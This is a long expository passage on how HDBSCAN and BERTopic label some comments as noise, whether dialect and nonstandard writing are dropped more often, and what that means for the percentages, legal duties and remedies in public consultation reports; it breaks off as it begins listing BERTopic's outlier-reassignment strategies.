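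The same correction doesn't always change which method scores higher. In Egger's tests, BERTopic had a higher silhouette than TriTopic, 0.063 against 0.046, though it matched the known categories less well. Multiplying BERTopic's score by 81.2%, the share of documents it kept, gives 0.051, which is still slightly higher than TriTopic's.

Dhanapala and colleagues prefer HDBSCAN when purity matters more than coverage, and they base this on a score called B-Cubed precision. For each speech, it measures what proportion of the speeches in its cluster, including itself, have the same human label. HDBSCAN scored 0.673 and k-means 0.349. To include the noise, they treated each noise speech as a cluster of its own. But a cluster with one member always has a precision of 1, so 41.7% of the speeches got a perfect score for being left out. The average precision $x$ of the speeches that HDBSCAN did cluster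 follows from

$$0.417 \times 1 + 0.583x = 0.673,$$

which gives about 0.44. That is still better than k-means, but the lead shrinks from 0.32 to 0.09.

Coherence, which ignores everything but the top words, has a different weakness. The version that de Groot and colleagues used compares how often two words occur in the same text with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{NPMI}(u,v) = \frac{\log\dfrac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}}{-\log P(u,v)}.$$

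Suppose that, of 1,000 comments, 100 contain "bus", 50 contain "late" and 30 contain both. The pair scores about 0.51. Suppose also that "disnae" occurs in 20 comments on all kinds of subjects, and that three of those comments mention a bus. "Bus" and "disnae" then score only about 0.07. If enough dialect comments joined the transport cluster to make "disnae" one of its top words, the coherence would fall, even though the cluster would represent more of the people who complained about buses.

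More noise doesn't always bring higher coherence. Among Egger's four collections, BERTopic's topics were most coherent for the scientific abstracts, which had 15.1% noise, even though AG News had 27.8%. The risk arises when a team compares settings on one collection by coherence alone.

Density-based clustering validation (DBCV), a score designed for methods like HDBSCAN, takes some account of noise. It gives each cluster $C_i$ a validity $V(C_i)$ between -1 and 1, based on how dense the cluster is and how well it is separated from the others. With $N$ documents in total, including noise, the score is

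$$\text{DBCV} = \sum_i \frac{|C_i|}{N}\,V(C_i).$$

Discarding a comment reduces the weights by the same amount whether the comment is empty or a clear complaint in dialect. The score can still go up, however. If all 100 comments are in clusters with a validity of 0.5, the score is 0.50. If HDBSCAN drops the 20 most awkward comments and the validity of the remaining clusters rises to 0.7, the score is $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$.

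Lin and colleagues included coverage in their tuning score, which few of the other studies did. Coverage had a weight of 0.15, compared with 0.35 for the silhouette, 0.25 for another measure of separation and 0.25 for agreement between seeds. A setting that lost some coverage could therefore still get the best score by producing better-separated clusters.

Their study is also one of the few that indicate what the noise posts contained. After the clustering, the researchers read all 291 posts, including the 72 that HDBSCAN had labelled noise, and assigned all but 24 to one of four broad concerns, such as the fairness of the review process. Those 24 gave too little evidence to classify. Even if all of them were noise posts, the other 48 of the 72, or two thirds, expressed a concern that a human reader could identify.

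## Whether nonstandard writing is labelled noise more often

No published study appears to compare how often comments are labelled noise by the writer's dialect, first language or education, so the evidence is indirect. In the closest studies, researchers clustered survey answers before and after correcting typing errors, or ran a different kind of outlier detector on tweets in dialect.

### Correcting the typing errors in a survey

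In *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic*, Jiang, Liu and Fisher (2026) analysed 14,238 answers in which 4,873 US childcare providers described the biggest challenges facing them and their families. They ran BERTopic on the text before and after correcting 1,163 typing errors, such as "Uncertanty", that seemed likely to affect the topics. Three further conditions used the corrected text with a larger embedding model, with the survey question added to each answer, or with both. They ran each condition 18 times, varying the number of topics and the random seed.

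BERTopic labelled 27.3% to 40.6% of the answers as noise, depending on the condition, and generally labelled fewer as noise when the text was cleaner. This is the best available sign that irregular spelling raises the noise share in a real survey.

The effect of the corrections alone can't have been more than 13.3 percentage points, the whole range. It was probably much smaller, because the condition that kept the most answers also had the added question and the larger model. The 1,163 errors can have directly affected at most 8% of the answers, although correcting one answer can also change its neighbours' labels.

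Typing errors are a mild form of nonstandard writing. Correcting "Uncertanty" restores a word that the embedding model handles well, while putting a Scots comment into standard English may mean changing several words and some of the grammar.

Before embedding the raw and corrected answers, Jiang and colleagues removed punctuation and stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "it". A list of English stop words may include "doesn't" but is unlikely to include its Scots equivalent, "disnae". This step could therefore remove the word from a standard comment but leave it in the Scots version, making the two less alike. In the conditions with the added question, the embedding model received the full text, so some of the improvement in those conditions may have come from keeping the stop words.

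Jiang and colleagues recorded the providers' education and race but did not report exclusions for any group. They compared topics only over time and between home-based and center-based providers. Their data could supply at least part of the missing comparison without a new survey. For example, 390 of the providers had no education beyond high school. If they answered as often as everyone else, they wrote about 1,140 answers, enough to estimate the share labelled noise to within about three percentage points. The real margin would be somewhat wider because the same people answered several times. Education is also only a rough guide to how someone writes.

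### A detector that flagged dialect tweets

In *FAIROD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021) tested an outlier detector on 3,982 tweets, about a fifth of them in African American English. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each item into a few numbers and then reconstructs it from them. It flags the items it reconstructs worst, usually because they don't follow the most common patterns in the data.

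The detector was meant to find abusive tweets, which made up 5% of each dialect group. It flagged 3.69% of the tweets in mainstream English (roughly 118) and 10.15% of those in African American English (roughly 81). Abuse doesn't explain the difference, because it was equally common in both groups and the detector could barely recognise it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.57 for mainstream tweets and 0.55 for African American English tweets.

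Shekhar and colleagues ran the same kind of detector on other data, again with one group four times as large as the other:

| Data | Smaller group | Larger group flagged | Smaller group flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | African American English | 3.69% | 10.15% | 2.75 |
| Credit card clients | Aged 25 or under | 4.45% | 6.40% | 1.44 |
| Census records | Women | 3.58% | 4.33% | 1.21 |
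| Possible web advertisements | Chosen at random | 2.86% | 3.18% | 1.11 |

The last row is a control in which the groups were random. The detector flagged them at nearly the same rate, even though one was much smaller. A small group therefore seems to need some measurable difference from the rest before a detector flags it more often, and the differences between the tweets were evidently large enough.

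HDBSCAN may not treat these tweets the same way. Each tweet had 10,000 features, which suggests word counts rather than the embeddings that BERTopic uses. Word counts exaggerate differences in spelling. A program assigned the dialects, and Shekhar and colleagues kept only tweets for which it gave a probability above 0.7, which probably removed many that mixed the two varieties. The two groups may also have tweeted about different subjects.

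The ratio of 2.75 can't hold in most consultations. If HDBSCAN labelled 40% of standard comments as noise, it would have to label 110% of dialect comments as noise to keep the same ratio. The difference in percentage points is easier to interpret when noise shares are this high.

### Why a small group can look unusual

Outlier detectors flag statistically rare items, and members of a minority are rare by definition. Shekhar and colleagues warn that detectors can therefore wrongly flag members of a social minority as outliers.

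Deepak P and Abraham (2020), in *Fair Outlier Detection*, explain how this can happen in methods that use nearest neighbours. They imagine a dataset that is 75% men and 25% women, in which people of the same gender tend to be closer together, and compare a man and a woman who are equally unusual. The man has plenty of other men nearby. Because the dataset has fewer women, the woman's nearest neighbours include more men, who are farther away, so the method rates her as more isolated.

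The same can happen to dialect comments, and it is more likely when they are spread across many topics. Suppose 150 of 3,000 comments are in Scots and are divided evenly among 30 topics, five to each. With BERTopic's defaults, an isolated group needs 11 comments to become a cluster, so HDBSCAN would label any of these groups of five as noise if the embedding and UMAP kept it apart from the other comments. If all 150 comments had been about the same bus route, they could easily have formed a cluster.

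Deepak P and Abraham also describe the opposite case, in which a minority sits close together in one corner of the data. Each member then has near neighbours, so the method flags none of them. Dialect comments with a large shared shift could likewise form their own clusters, so a low noise share among them does not by itself show that the report counts them properly.

### Simulations of small and variable groups

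Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, tested these effects on artificial data, where they could change one property at a time. They created two groups of 1,000 points, with 15 features per point. Five features differed between the groups, five distinguished the true outliers from the other points, and five were irrelevant. Both groups began with the same share of true outliers. These outliers formed their own clusters in one version of the data and were scattered in the other.

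Ding and colleagues then altered one group and ran four detectors. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Isolation forest cuts the data at random places and flags points that a few cuts can separate from the rest. The other two were an autoencoder and FairOD, a version of the autoencoder. Shekhar and colleagues designed FairOD to flag groups at equal rates. The table omits FairOD because it corrects for group differences during training, which HDBSCAN does not do.

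| Change to one group | Possible counterpart in a consultation | LOF | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer members | Few people write in dialect | Flags fewer of them | Flags more | Flags more |
| More variable features, scattered outliers | Each person spells differently | More false flags | More false flags | More false flags |
| Several small subgroups | Dialect comments cover many topics | Many more false flags | Slightly more | More |

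Ding and colleagues shrank a group by removing up to 80% of its members at random, which left the remaining points farther apart. Isolation forest then needed fewer cuts to separate these points, so it flagged more of them. LOF flagged fewer because it compared each point with neighbours that were also far apart, which made the point look less unusual. So having few dialect writers doesn't raise the flag rate under every method.

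HDBSCAN may or may not label dialect comments as noise more often, because it can select a sparse group as long as the group has enough members. If dialect comments form a separate group, the share labelled as noise might therefore jump when the group falls below the minimum size, instead of rising gradually.

The results for variable features are more consistent. When the true outliers were scattered, all the detectors, including FairOD, made more mistakes in the more variable group. This variability is like that in a consultation where people misspell different words in different ways. But when the true outliers formed clusters, the added variability had little effect on any detector.

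The match with dialect comments is loose for several reasons. The artificial groups were extremely far apart. Their means differed by 15 standard deviations on each of the five group features, which puts two ordinary points from different groups about 34 units apart:

$$\sqrt{5 \times 15^2 + 15 \times 2} \approx 34.$$

Two points from the same group are typically about $\sqrt{15 \times 2} \approx 5.5$ apart, so the distance between groups is about six times as large. In the earlier example based on Yang's tweets, the dialect comment was only 1.6 times as far from its neighbours as they were from one another.

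Ding and colleagues also had each detector flag as many points as there were true outliers, so flagging more of one group meant flagging fewer of the other. HDBSCAN has no such quota and can label most of both groups as noise.

They did not run UMAP first, either. UMAP might cancel some of the effect of irregular spelling, or it might strengthen the effect of small subgroups by separating them from other comments. Ding and colleagues caution that their simulations may not closely match real data. The results show how a group could lose comments, but not how many comments a consultation would lose.

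### Patterns inside the noise

Noise can contain groups of similar students, as Paz (2025) found in *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer for Student Analytics*, which studied 1,343 civil engineering students in Argentina. Paz described each student with 44 features, such as failed courses and gaps between enrolments, then used UMAP and DBSCAN to look for typical paths through the degree. DBSCAN labelled 356 students, or 26.5%, as noise. Paz merged another 140 students with the noise, considering their clusters of fewer than 40 too small to be useful.

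Paz then examined the students whom DBSCAN had labelled noise. They were about the same age as the others and had similar difficulties with their courses, but had shorter gaps between enrolments. They also varied less than the clustered students, whereas unrelated outliers would be expected to vary more. Clustering them separately produced at least two distinct groups, and HDBSCAN found some smaller ones.

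This supports the idea that a density-based method can discard a coherent minority, but it is weak evidence about dialect, because the data contained no text and DBSCAN can miss sparse groups that HDBSCAN would find. Some methods also produce groups even from data without real structure, although Paz reports that the two groups were well separated. The data included measures of neighbourhood poverty, but Paz did not report whether poorer students were more likely to be labelled noise.

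A team that reports only clusters above a certain size can lose a dialect group even after HDBSCAN has found it. In the student data, merging the small clusters after HDBSCAN removed 10.4% of the students from the typical paths. Paz trained the early-warning classifier only on the 847 students who remained.

### Short and vague answers

Dialect probably doesn't account for much of the noise in a typical consultation. Dialect and standard versions of a text usually have similar embeddings, with average similarities of 0.92 or higher in Yang's tests. UMAP also tends to pull isolated comments towards their neighbours. Noise shares are high in many collections where nobody has singled out dialect. In *The Impact of COVID-19 on Twitter Ego Networks* (2025), for example, HDBSCAN labelled about 72.66% of tweets as noise even with the settings that produced the least noise.

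Short answers could explain a good part of this. In the childcare survey, 34.6% of answers had five words or fewer, and 7.4% were a single word. Jiang and colleagues added the survey question to give the embedding model more context for such answers. The larger model with the question kept the most answers of any condition, but without the question it kept fewer than the default model. This suggests that missing context was part of the problem. We don't know how many of the short answers became noise, because the study doesn't report the share of noise by answer length.

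Length can also create a difference between groups when style has no effect at all. Suppose HDBSCAN labels 60% of short comments and 30% of long ones as noise, whoever wrote them. If 30% of the comments in standard English are short, their noise share is

$$0.3 \times 60\% + 0.7 \times 30\% = 39\%.$$

If 60% of the comments by second-language writers are short, theirs is

$$0.6 \times 60\% + 0.4 \times 30\% = 48\%.$$

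HDBSCAN labels nine percentage points more of the second-language writers' comments as noise, although their phrasing makes no difference. An analyst who compared comments of similar length would find no gap.

The nine-point difference still matters, because these writers are missing from the topics more often whatever the cause, and a council that wants to hear from everyone should care about that. The cause does affect the choice of remedy, since a better embedding model for dialect won't help much if the problem is that the comments are only three words long. A full study would therefore report the overall difference between groups and test the effect of style separately.

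### A direct test with paired rewrites

The rewriting test suggested earlier for a single comment can measure the effect of style if it covers enough comments. Suppose a council has 100 comments in Scots about transport, which readers have identified by hand. Fluent Scots speakers rewrite each one in standard English, keeping the information the same and the length similar. Other readers then reject any pairs whose meanings differ.

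The analyst clusters the full consultation once with the Scots versions and once with the standard ones, keeping the other comments, the embedding model and the settings the same. The two versions in each pair have the same subject and nearly the same length, so neither subject nor length can explain a consistent difference in how often they are labelled noise.

It is better to start from real dialect comments, because Yang's results suggest that having a program convert standard comments into dialect would probably underestimate the effect. A language model could draft the standard versions to save time, but it might tidy up a confused argument, so the readers would need to check for this.

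One run might give these invented results:

| | Standard version in a cluster | Standard version is noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scots version in a cluster | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| Scots version is noise | 18 | 24 | 42 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The first measure is the difference in noise share, which is 12 percentage points (42% for the Scots versions and 30% for the standard ones). The ratio of the two shares is 1.4.

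A label flip is a pair in which only one version is labelled noise. There are 24 flips here. In 18 the Scots version is the one labelled noise, and in 6 it is the standard version. The difference of 12 points reflects the gap between these two numbers, not the total number of flips. If style had no effect, the flips should divide about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would have a probability of about 2%.

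Neither measure counts dialect comments that end up in a cluster of their own. To capture these, the analyst identifies the main transport cluster in each run, which is the one with the largest number of standard-English transport comments from outside the test. Fragmentation is the percentage of clustered test comments outside this main cluster. If it contains 44 of the 58 clustered Scots versions and 67 of the 70 clustered standard versions, fragmentation is $14/58 \approx 24\%$ for Scots and $3/70 \approx 4\%$ for standard English.

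The council's report would count 44 of the 100 comments under transport if they were written in Scots, and 67 if they were written in standard English. The higher noise share accounts for 12 of the 23 missing comments and fragmentation for the other 11, so a study that measured only noise would miss almost half of the loss.

### Separating style from chance

A single run isn't enough to show whether nonstandard writing is labelled noise more often, because UMAP's result is partly random. *Detecting sub-populations in online health communities* (2025), a study of messages about breastfeeding, handled this randomness by running BERTopic once and using the same clusters throughout. That keeps a description consistent, but in a paired test a random change could look like an effect of dialect.

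The analyst should run both versions of the consultation with, say, 20 seeds each. For comment $i$, let $p_i^{\text{Scots}}$ and $p_i^{\text{std}}$ be the proportions of runs in which each version is noise. The average difference over $n$ comments is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_i^{\text{Scots}} - p_i^{\text{std}}\right).$$

If a comment is noise in 14 of 20 runs in Scots and in 6 of 20 in standard English, it contributes a difference in noise rate of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. Because every run uses the same comments, 100 comments run with 20 seeds give a sample of 100 for comparing the dialects, not 2,000.

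Some labels will flip between runs even when the text stays the same. The analyst can measure this by comparing repeated runs of the Scots version. If two such runs typically differ on 16 of the 100 comments, most of the 24 flips in the example could be random. The uneven split would still point to an effect of style, because random flips should go both ways equally often.

Rewriting can also change a comment's position for reasons unrelated to dialect. As a control, the same people could rewrite 100 standard comments in different standard words. If this lowers the noise share by one percentage point, the estimated effect of dialect falls from 12 points to 11.

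With 100 pairs, the estimate from the single run above has a 95% margin of error of about ±9 percentage points. Reducing that to ±5 points would take about 350 pairs, or fewer if averaging over seeds removes much of the random variation.

The test result also depends on how many dialect comments are in the corpus. If the analyst replaces all 100 at once, the Scots comments can form their own cluster, as they could in the real consultation. If the analyst puts one Scots comment at a time into an otherwise standard corpus, that comment has no dialect neighbours and may be labelled noise or join the main cluster. Adding Scots comments to reach 350 pairs would also change the result, so a larger study should combine several consultations or test the comments in batches.

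Repeating the test with 5, 20 and 100 Scots comments on the same topic would show how group size affects the result. If dialect shifts the comments in a shared direction, noise should be most common in the smallest groups and fragmentation more common in the larger ones. If dialect shifts each comment in a different direction, group size should matter much less.

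## What happens to unclustered comments in consultation reports

BERTopic lists the comments labelled -1 in the same table as its topics, so whoever writes the report has to decide what to do with that row. According to the BERTopic documentation, topic -1 "should typically be ignored". In the example there, which uses a public collection of about 18,800 newsgroup posts, that would mean ignoring 4,630 posts, or about 25%. The next largest topic has 693. In Grootendorst's tutorial on the same collection, it would mean ignoring 7,288 posts, or about 39%.

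In *How to Tune BERTopic Parameters for News Data*, Ricoritz2001 asked about settings on the package's discussion forum. The person who replied wasn't bothered by outliers, because the package mainly serves to find topics and doesn't have to assign one to every document. That makes sense for a researcher who wants to know which subjects come up, but a council usually also wants to report how many people raised each subject, and for that it needs the unassigned comments. The same person suggested reassigning the outliers once the topics are settled, a step that a team will skip if it ignores topic -1.

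In *Clustering*, a lesson on grouping 20,000 documents, Race writes that the points HDBSCAN labels as noise aren't necessarily noise and that analysts shouldn't ignore them altogether. Race suggests scoring how strongly each point belongs to nearby clusters.

### What happens when staff read the comments

The *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026) describes a conventional analysis, in which staff read some of the responses to find common themes. A trained team then reads all the responses, matches each to the list of themes, and reports how often each theme appeared. At least one person would read the Scots complaint about the number 14 bus and probably count it under transport.

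Manual analysis also misses comments. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) notes that analysts sometimes cover only a sample of responses to a large consultation. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had two policy advisers label 1,200 responses between them. DSIT's *Consult* reports that they made procedural errors on 29 of these (about 2.4%), including skipping all or part of a response.

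Staff can also miss rare issues when they draw up the list of themes. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends basing the list on 100 to 200 responses. If 1% of participants raise an issue, a random sample of 100 responses will miss it about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$), and a sample of 200 about 13% of the time. Staff can then add the issue only if they read beyond the sample and come across it.

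A random sample gives every comment the same chance of being included, whatever its language. HDBSCAN does not guarantee this, so leaving out 20% of comments as noise could distort the results more than leaving out half of them at random.

### The "unclassifiable" answers in France's Grand Débat

No published consultation report appears to both use HDBSCAN and give the share of comments it labeled as noise. The closest example from a government is the report on France's Grand Débat National, which President Macron launched in January 2019 in response to the yellow vest protests. The 78 open questions in its online questionnaire drew about five million written answers. The polling company OpinionWay and its subcontractor QWAM sorted these answers with QWAM's own software, which may not have used HDBSCAN.

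Bellet, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *For more transparency in the automatic analysis of public consultations*, examined the results. For every question, the official report gave a list of categories with percentages, followed by a line for answers that fitted none of them. One question asked how to represent different political views better:

| Category | Share of all 118,356 contributions | Share of written answers |
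|---|---|---|
| Introduce proportional representation | 42.0% | 61.3% |
| Other contributions | 9.9% | 14.5% |
| Change the voting rules | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Too rarely cited or unclassifiable | 20.0% | 29.2% |
| No answer | 31.5% | |

The middle column comes from the official report. Its percentages can add up to more than 100 because one answer could belong to several categories. The last column leaves out blank answers. About 23,700 people, or 29% of those who answered, wrote something that the report didn't place in any category.

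This is still better than dropping such answers without mention, because readers can see how many there were, though not what they were about. According to Bellet and colleagues, the unclassifiable share was typically between 15% and 30%, and these answers might have been angry outbursts or original ideas. They also found it hard to tell how "unclassifiable" differed from "other contributions", which had subheadings such as "other points about political parties".

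The phrase "too rarely cited" suggests that the analysts left out categories below a certain size. The smallest category listed for this question had 0.4% of the contributions, or roughly 470. But size can't be the whole explanation, because when Bellet and colleagues read and labelled answers by hand, they found themes missing from the official report that were more common than some of those listed.

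The share of answers left unclassified doesn't tell readers how reliably the rest were classified. One question asked whom people trusted to represent them, and the official report put 13.2% of answers in the unclassifiable group. Bellet and colleagues sorted the answers into the official categories in four ways, each time adjusting the cutoff so that 13.2% were left over. Voting and elections had 3.8% of the answers in the official report but 22% to 31% in their versions. They believe the official report underestimated this category, probably because it too rarely put one answer into several categories, and that their own figures are likely closer to the truth. Category sizes also varied among their four versions, so they depended on the method even when the same share was left out.

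In an answer on the French National Assembly's website, the government stated that all contributions to the debate had been processed and analysed. This can be true even if 20% of answers were unclassifiable, because software can process an answer without assigning it to a theme. Many participants would probably take the statement to mean more than software processing.

In another parliamentary answer on the Assemblée nationale website, the government said that the software matched answers by their vocabulary and staff then picked out the proposals. Matching by vocabulary could easily miss irregular spellings and regional words, and Bellet and colleagues note that the answers ranged from very formal to very colloquial. Nobody outside the companies can check whether colloquial answers were more often unclassifiable, because the companies published only totals, not the category of each answer.

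### Reports that give no share

Some analyses never produce a figure for the comments left out. According to the Department for Transport, the health department used topic modelling to analyse a consultation on smoking and youth vaping for a report published in 2024, and officials labelled each topic after reading a sample of representative quotes. Only some topic modelling methods leave comments unassigned. But if the quotes come from the middle of each topic, officials are unlikely to see an oddly worded comment at the edge, let alone one outside every topic.

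Another analysis, of the Big Listen consultation by Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, used an LLM to find themes. Analysts checked each theme against the 20 sentences most similar to it but did not match themes to individual responses, so nobody can calculate how many responses fitted no theme. This matters less if the report describes the themes without giving percentages.

The table compares four analyses by how they handled the comments outside their topics.

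| Analysis | What happened to the other comments | Share stated | Base of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Débat, question on political views | Listed as too rare or unclassifiable | 20.0% | All contributions, including blanks |
| Brasil Participativo, by Ferreira and colleagues | Put in a topic named "Outliers" | No | Only proposals with a topic, for the comparison with official headings |
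| Japanese election opinions, by nishio | Left out of the groups | About 90% | All 7,574 opinions |
| US city council meetings, in *PUBLICSPEAK* | An LLM chose a topic for each comment | None left out | All identified public comments |

The two sources that state what share was left out count different things. nishio counts opinions that an LLM extracted, and one person may have expressed several. The share of opinions left out is therefore not the same as the share of people left out, and a report needs to state which share it gives.

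### Small clusters

A dialect comment can also disappear from the report after HDBSCAN has put it in a cluster. If 15 Scots complaints about buses form their own cluster beside the 212 in standard English, that cluster may be too small to make the final list. On the forum, Ricoritz2001 wanted 20 topics, and the person who answered suggested merging topics into larger ones to reach that number. Merging would keep the Scots complaints visible if the software put them in a transport topic, but not if it put them in a general "other" group.

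Ranking by size has a similar effect. Policy Lab, a UK government design team, worked with the Department for Transport on a prototype that sorted responses from a made-up dataset into theme groups and ranked the groups by how common they were. Policy Lab's *Lab Long Read* (2019) explains that sorting responses helps to show what the majority think and which responses are outliers. An official who reads only the first ten groups on such a list would miss a small dialect cluster, although its members agree with one of the largest groups.

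Some tools keep small groups on the map but don't name them all. A Japanese tool for listening to public opinion has a view that highlights "strong opinion groups", meaning dense spots on the scatter plot. According to *p broadband ai-2025-08-12* (2025), large datasets produced around 400 of them, and the developer considered it absurd to label every one. Anyone who explores the map can still find the opinions in an unlabelled group, but a reader in a hurry will probably see only the labels.

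A small group may also attract attention because it is unusual. nishio asked an LLM to pick out clusters with a unique point of view from a consultation on AI and copyright. Its choices included a cluster about illegal images in training data, but nishio found the clusters it rated lower more interesting and less familiar. An LLM could also select a dialect cluster because of its language rather than its point of view. If the cluster's most typical words were "aye" and "disnae", an LLM that names clusters from those words might call it "comments in Scots". The report would then present 15 people's complaints about late buses as an example of unusual language.

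### The case for showing only dense groups

nishio has argued that a report doesn't need to put every opinion in a cluster. nishio (2024) points out that a scatter plot already shows all the opinions, so the clusters only have to help people understand it. Forcing every point into a cluster makes the task harder than necessary, and an LLM then has to explain groups of opinions that don't belong together. nishio proposed picking out a few dense clumps and having the LLM explain only those.

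A few days later nishio tried this on opinions about the 2024 election for Japan's House of Representatives, in a project with a television news programme. With clusters limited to between 5 and 30 opinions, HDBSCAN found 79 clusters among the 7,574 opinions, averaging about nine each. nishio then turned the procedure into a reusable script for extracting dense clusters, which also worked on the copyright consultation.

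With the existing map, a television editor could read opinions only by moving the mouse over one point at a time, so finding a good one depended on luck. Reading 79 short groups takes far less time than reading more than 7,000 opinions. A presenter can also make a stronger case with an opinion that appears in five to 30 entries than with a single quote.

The method can also help some minorities. If five people who write in the same dialect make the same complaint in similar words, and their comments' embeddings are close enough together, those comments get their own cluster, just as a clump of 30 opinions from the majority would. Five opinions are less than 0.1% of 7,574, while the smallest category in the French example had 0.4% of the contributions.

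To form a group, comments have to be similar in wording as well as in meaning. A group may be dense because the issue is important to people or only because they copied the same text, so opinions outside the groups don't necessarily matter less.

The main objection is that participants expect every comment to count, and many put real work into their answers. On one question in the Grand Débat, a quarter of the answers had more than 178 words. Bellet and colleagues conclude that organisers should show people how the analysis used their individual answers. If a council did this with nishio's settings, and each person had given one opinion, it would have to tell about nine in ten people that no group in the report included theirs.

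This objection applies more to a council than to a television programme. The programme was looking for opinions worth discussing and had not promised to count them. nishio recommends the full map for an overview and the dense groups for a closer look, without claiming that either approach is better. In the tests that led to the proposal, nishio coloured the outliers light grey instead of deleting them, and suggested checking what percentage of the data each setting discards.

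Grey points show readers that other opinions exist and roughly how many there are, but not what they are. Showing them is still more honest than leaving a blank space. Reducing the number of grey points can leave too many points in one cluster. In the version that nishio preferred because it discarded little, the largest cluster seems to have contained 3,313 of the 3,970 points, and nishio would have liked it to be more divided.

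### How uneven noise changes the percentages

Suppose a council receives 1,000 comments, 900 in standard English and 100 in dialect. HDBSCAN labels 36% of the standard comments and 76% of the dialect comments as noise. That leaves 576 standard comments and 24 dialect comments, so the dialect writers' share falls from 10% of the comments received to 4% of those in the analysis.

If 20% of the standard writers and 60% of the dialect writers complain about buses, the true figure is 240 out of 1,000, or 24%. Assuming that noise is unrelated to the complaint within each group, the council will report

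$$\frac{0.20 \times 576 + 0.60 \times 24}{600} = 21.6\%.$$

Now suppose that 50 of the dialect writers, and nobody else, raise a second issue, the closure of a day centre. They are 5% of all participants, but only 12 of their comments remain after clustering, which is 2% of 600. With a minimum cluster size of 15, 12 comments are too few to form a topic, so the report won't list the day centre. The 12 comments count towards whatever clusters they ended up in.

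These noise shares are invented, and the gap of 40 percentage points is much larger than the evidence so far supports. In the childcare survey by Jiang and colleagues, all the changes to the text and the model together moved the noise share by at most 13.3 points. The table adds a case with a gap of ten points.

| | All comments | Noise shares of 36% and 76% | Noise shares of 39% and 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
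| Dialect writers | 10% | 4% | 8.5% |
| Complaint about buses | 24% | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| Closure of the day centre | 5% | 2% | 4.3% |

With the smaller gap, the figure for buses hardly changes. About 25 comments on the day centre remain, which is enough for a topic if they are similar to one another. The overall noise share is 40% in both cases, so a reader who knows only that figure can't tell whether the percentages are nearly right or an issue is missing.

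The general formula shows what matters. Let $n_g$ be the number of comments from group $g$, $r_g$ the proportion that HDBSCAN keeps, and $p_g$ the proportion that raise the issue. The reported share is

$$\frac{\sum_g n_g\, r_g\, p_g}{\sum_g n_g\, r_g}.$$

If HDBSCAN keeps the same proportion of every group, $r_g$ cancels out and the reported share is correct on average. Even a noise share of 74%, as in the student comments, wouldn't distort the percentages if the noise were unrelated to who wrote a comment or what it was about. But losing that many comments could still leave too few on a rare issue to form a topic.

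The choice of denominator can affect the percentages more than the uneven noise does. If the council divided the remaining complaints by all 1,000 comments instead of the 600 in clusters, it would report 13.0% for buses and 1.2% for the day centre. This treats every noise comment as raising neither issue. Dividing by 600 is closer to the truth here, but a council that does so should state that it left out 400 comments.

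Reports don't have to give exact percentages. The Department for Transport's internal guidance recommends phrases such as "a dominant view was" over "47% of respondents felt", because people choose whether to take part and analysts make coding errors. A report in this style would describe the bus complaints the same way at 21.6% as at 24%. The cautious wording doesn't help with the day centre, because officials can't describe an issue that isn't on their list.

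### What the law asks of officials

UK courts judge consultations by the Gunning principles, which the Supreme Court approved in the Moseley case in 2014. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, these require a public body to consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the product of the consultation into account. The last duty is the most likely to apply to unclustered comments.

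Sharpe Pritchard's *Lessons in public consultation* describes how the High Court found that Lambeth Council in London had acted unlawfully in setting up a trial scheme to reduce traffic in Dulwich. The council's decisive failing was not considering the consultation responses conscientiously. HSF Kramer's *Challenges to the Jet Zero Strategy grounded* describes a challenge to the government's plan for cleaner aviation. One argument was that the minister had failed to consider responses in favour of a particular kind of measure, but the court dismissed all 12 grounds of the challenge.

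The principles don't cover every request for opinions. The Court of Appeal has held that a public body isn't necessarily running a formal consultation when it voluntarily asks an interested party for its views on a fairly developed proposal, according to Inner Temple Library's *Seeking views on “sufficiently crystallised” proposals will not always engage Gunning requirements* (2025). But Kingsley Napley describes a case in which a public survey was "at the heart" of a consultation, so whether the duties apply to a council's online survey depends on the circumstances.

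In US rulemaking, federal agencies must consider and respond to significant comments, as the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). A comment's significance depends on its content, not on how many people sent it. One person who finds an error in an agency's data may be entitled to an answer, but HDBSCAN could easily label that comment as noise because nobody else made the point. An agency that responded only to clustered comments would therefore risk leaving significant ones unanswered.

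No UK ruling appears to have decided whether officials can rely on software that leaves some responses out. The closest official text is DSIT's May 2025 public record of its own LLM-based tool. In it, DSIT acknowledges "legal and process-based concerns" about using AI while preserving "the need for all responses to be appropriately read and considered". It was then working on these questions with lawyers. DSIT has since begun testing the tool on a few live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

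A council could argue that an accurate summary is enough to meet its duty to consider the product of the consultation, but that is harder to argue if the summary leaves out an issue that 50 people raised. The council is in a much better position if staff have read the comments labelled -1 and recorded what was in them.

Those 50 people might never learn that they have grounds for complaint. Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains in the lecture *AI and Public Law* (2025) that opaque software makes errors harder to find and that public bodies have no general duty to give reasons for their decisions. Someone who challenges an automated decision may need the court to order disclosure of the code and hear experts on how it works, which is expensive. A list of all comments with their assigned topics, including -1, would let participants look up their own comments without going to court,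 but the council would have to remove personal details before publishing it.

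## Ways to keep unusual comments in the analysis

If a council published a list of comments with their cluster labels, hundreds of people might find theirs marked -1, HDBSCAN's label for noise. The council can avoid this by assigning those comments to topics after clustering, using a method without a noise label, changing the text before embedding, or having a person or a language model read each comment. All of these options have drawbacks, and some can put a dialect comment under the wrong topic.

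### Assigning noise to existing topics

BERTopic has a function called reduce_outliers that moves comments from -1 into the topics HDBSCAN has already found. The analyst chooses one of four strategies for finding the best topic:
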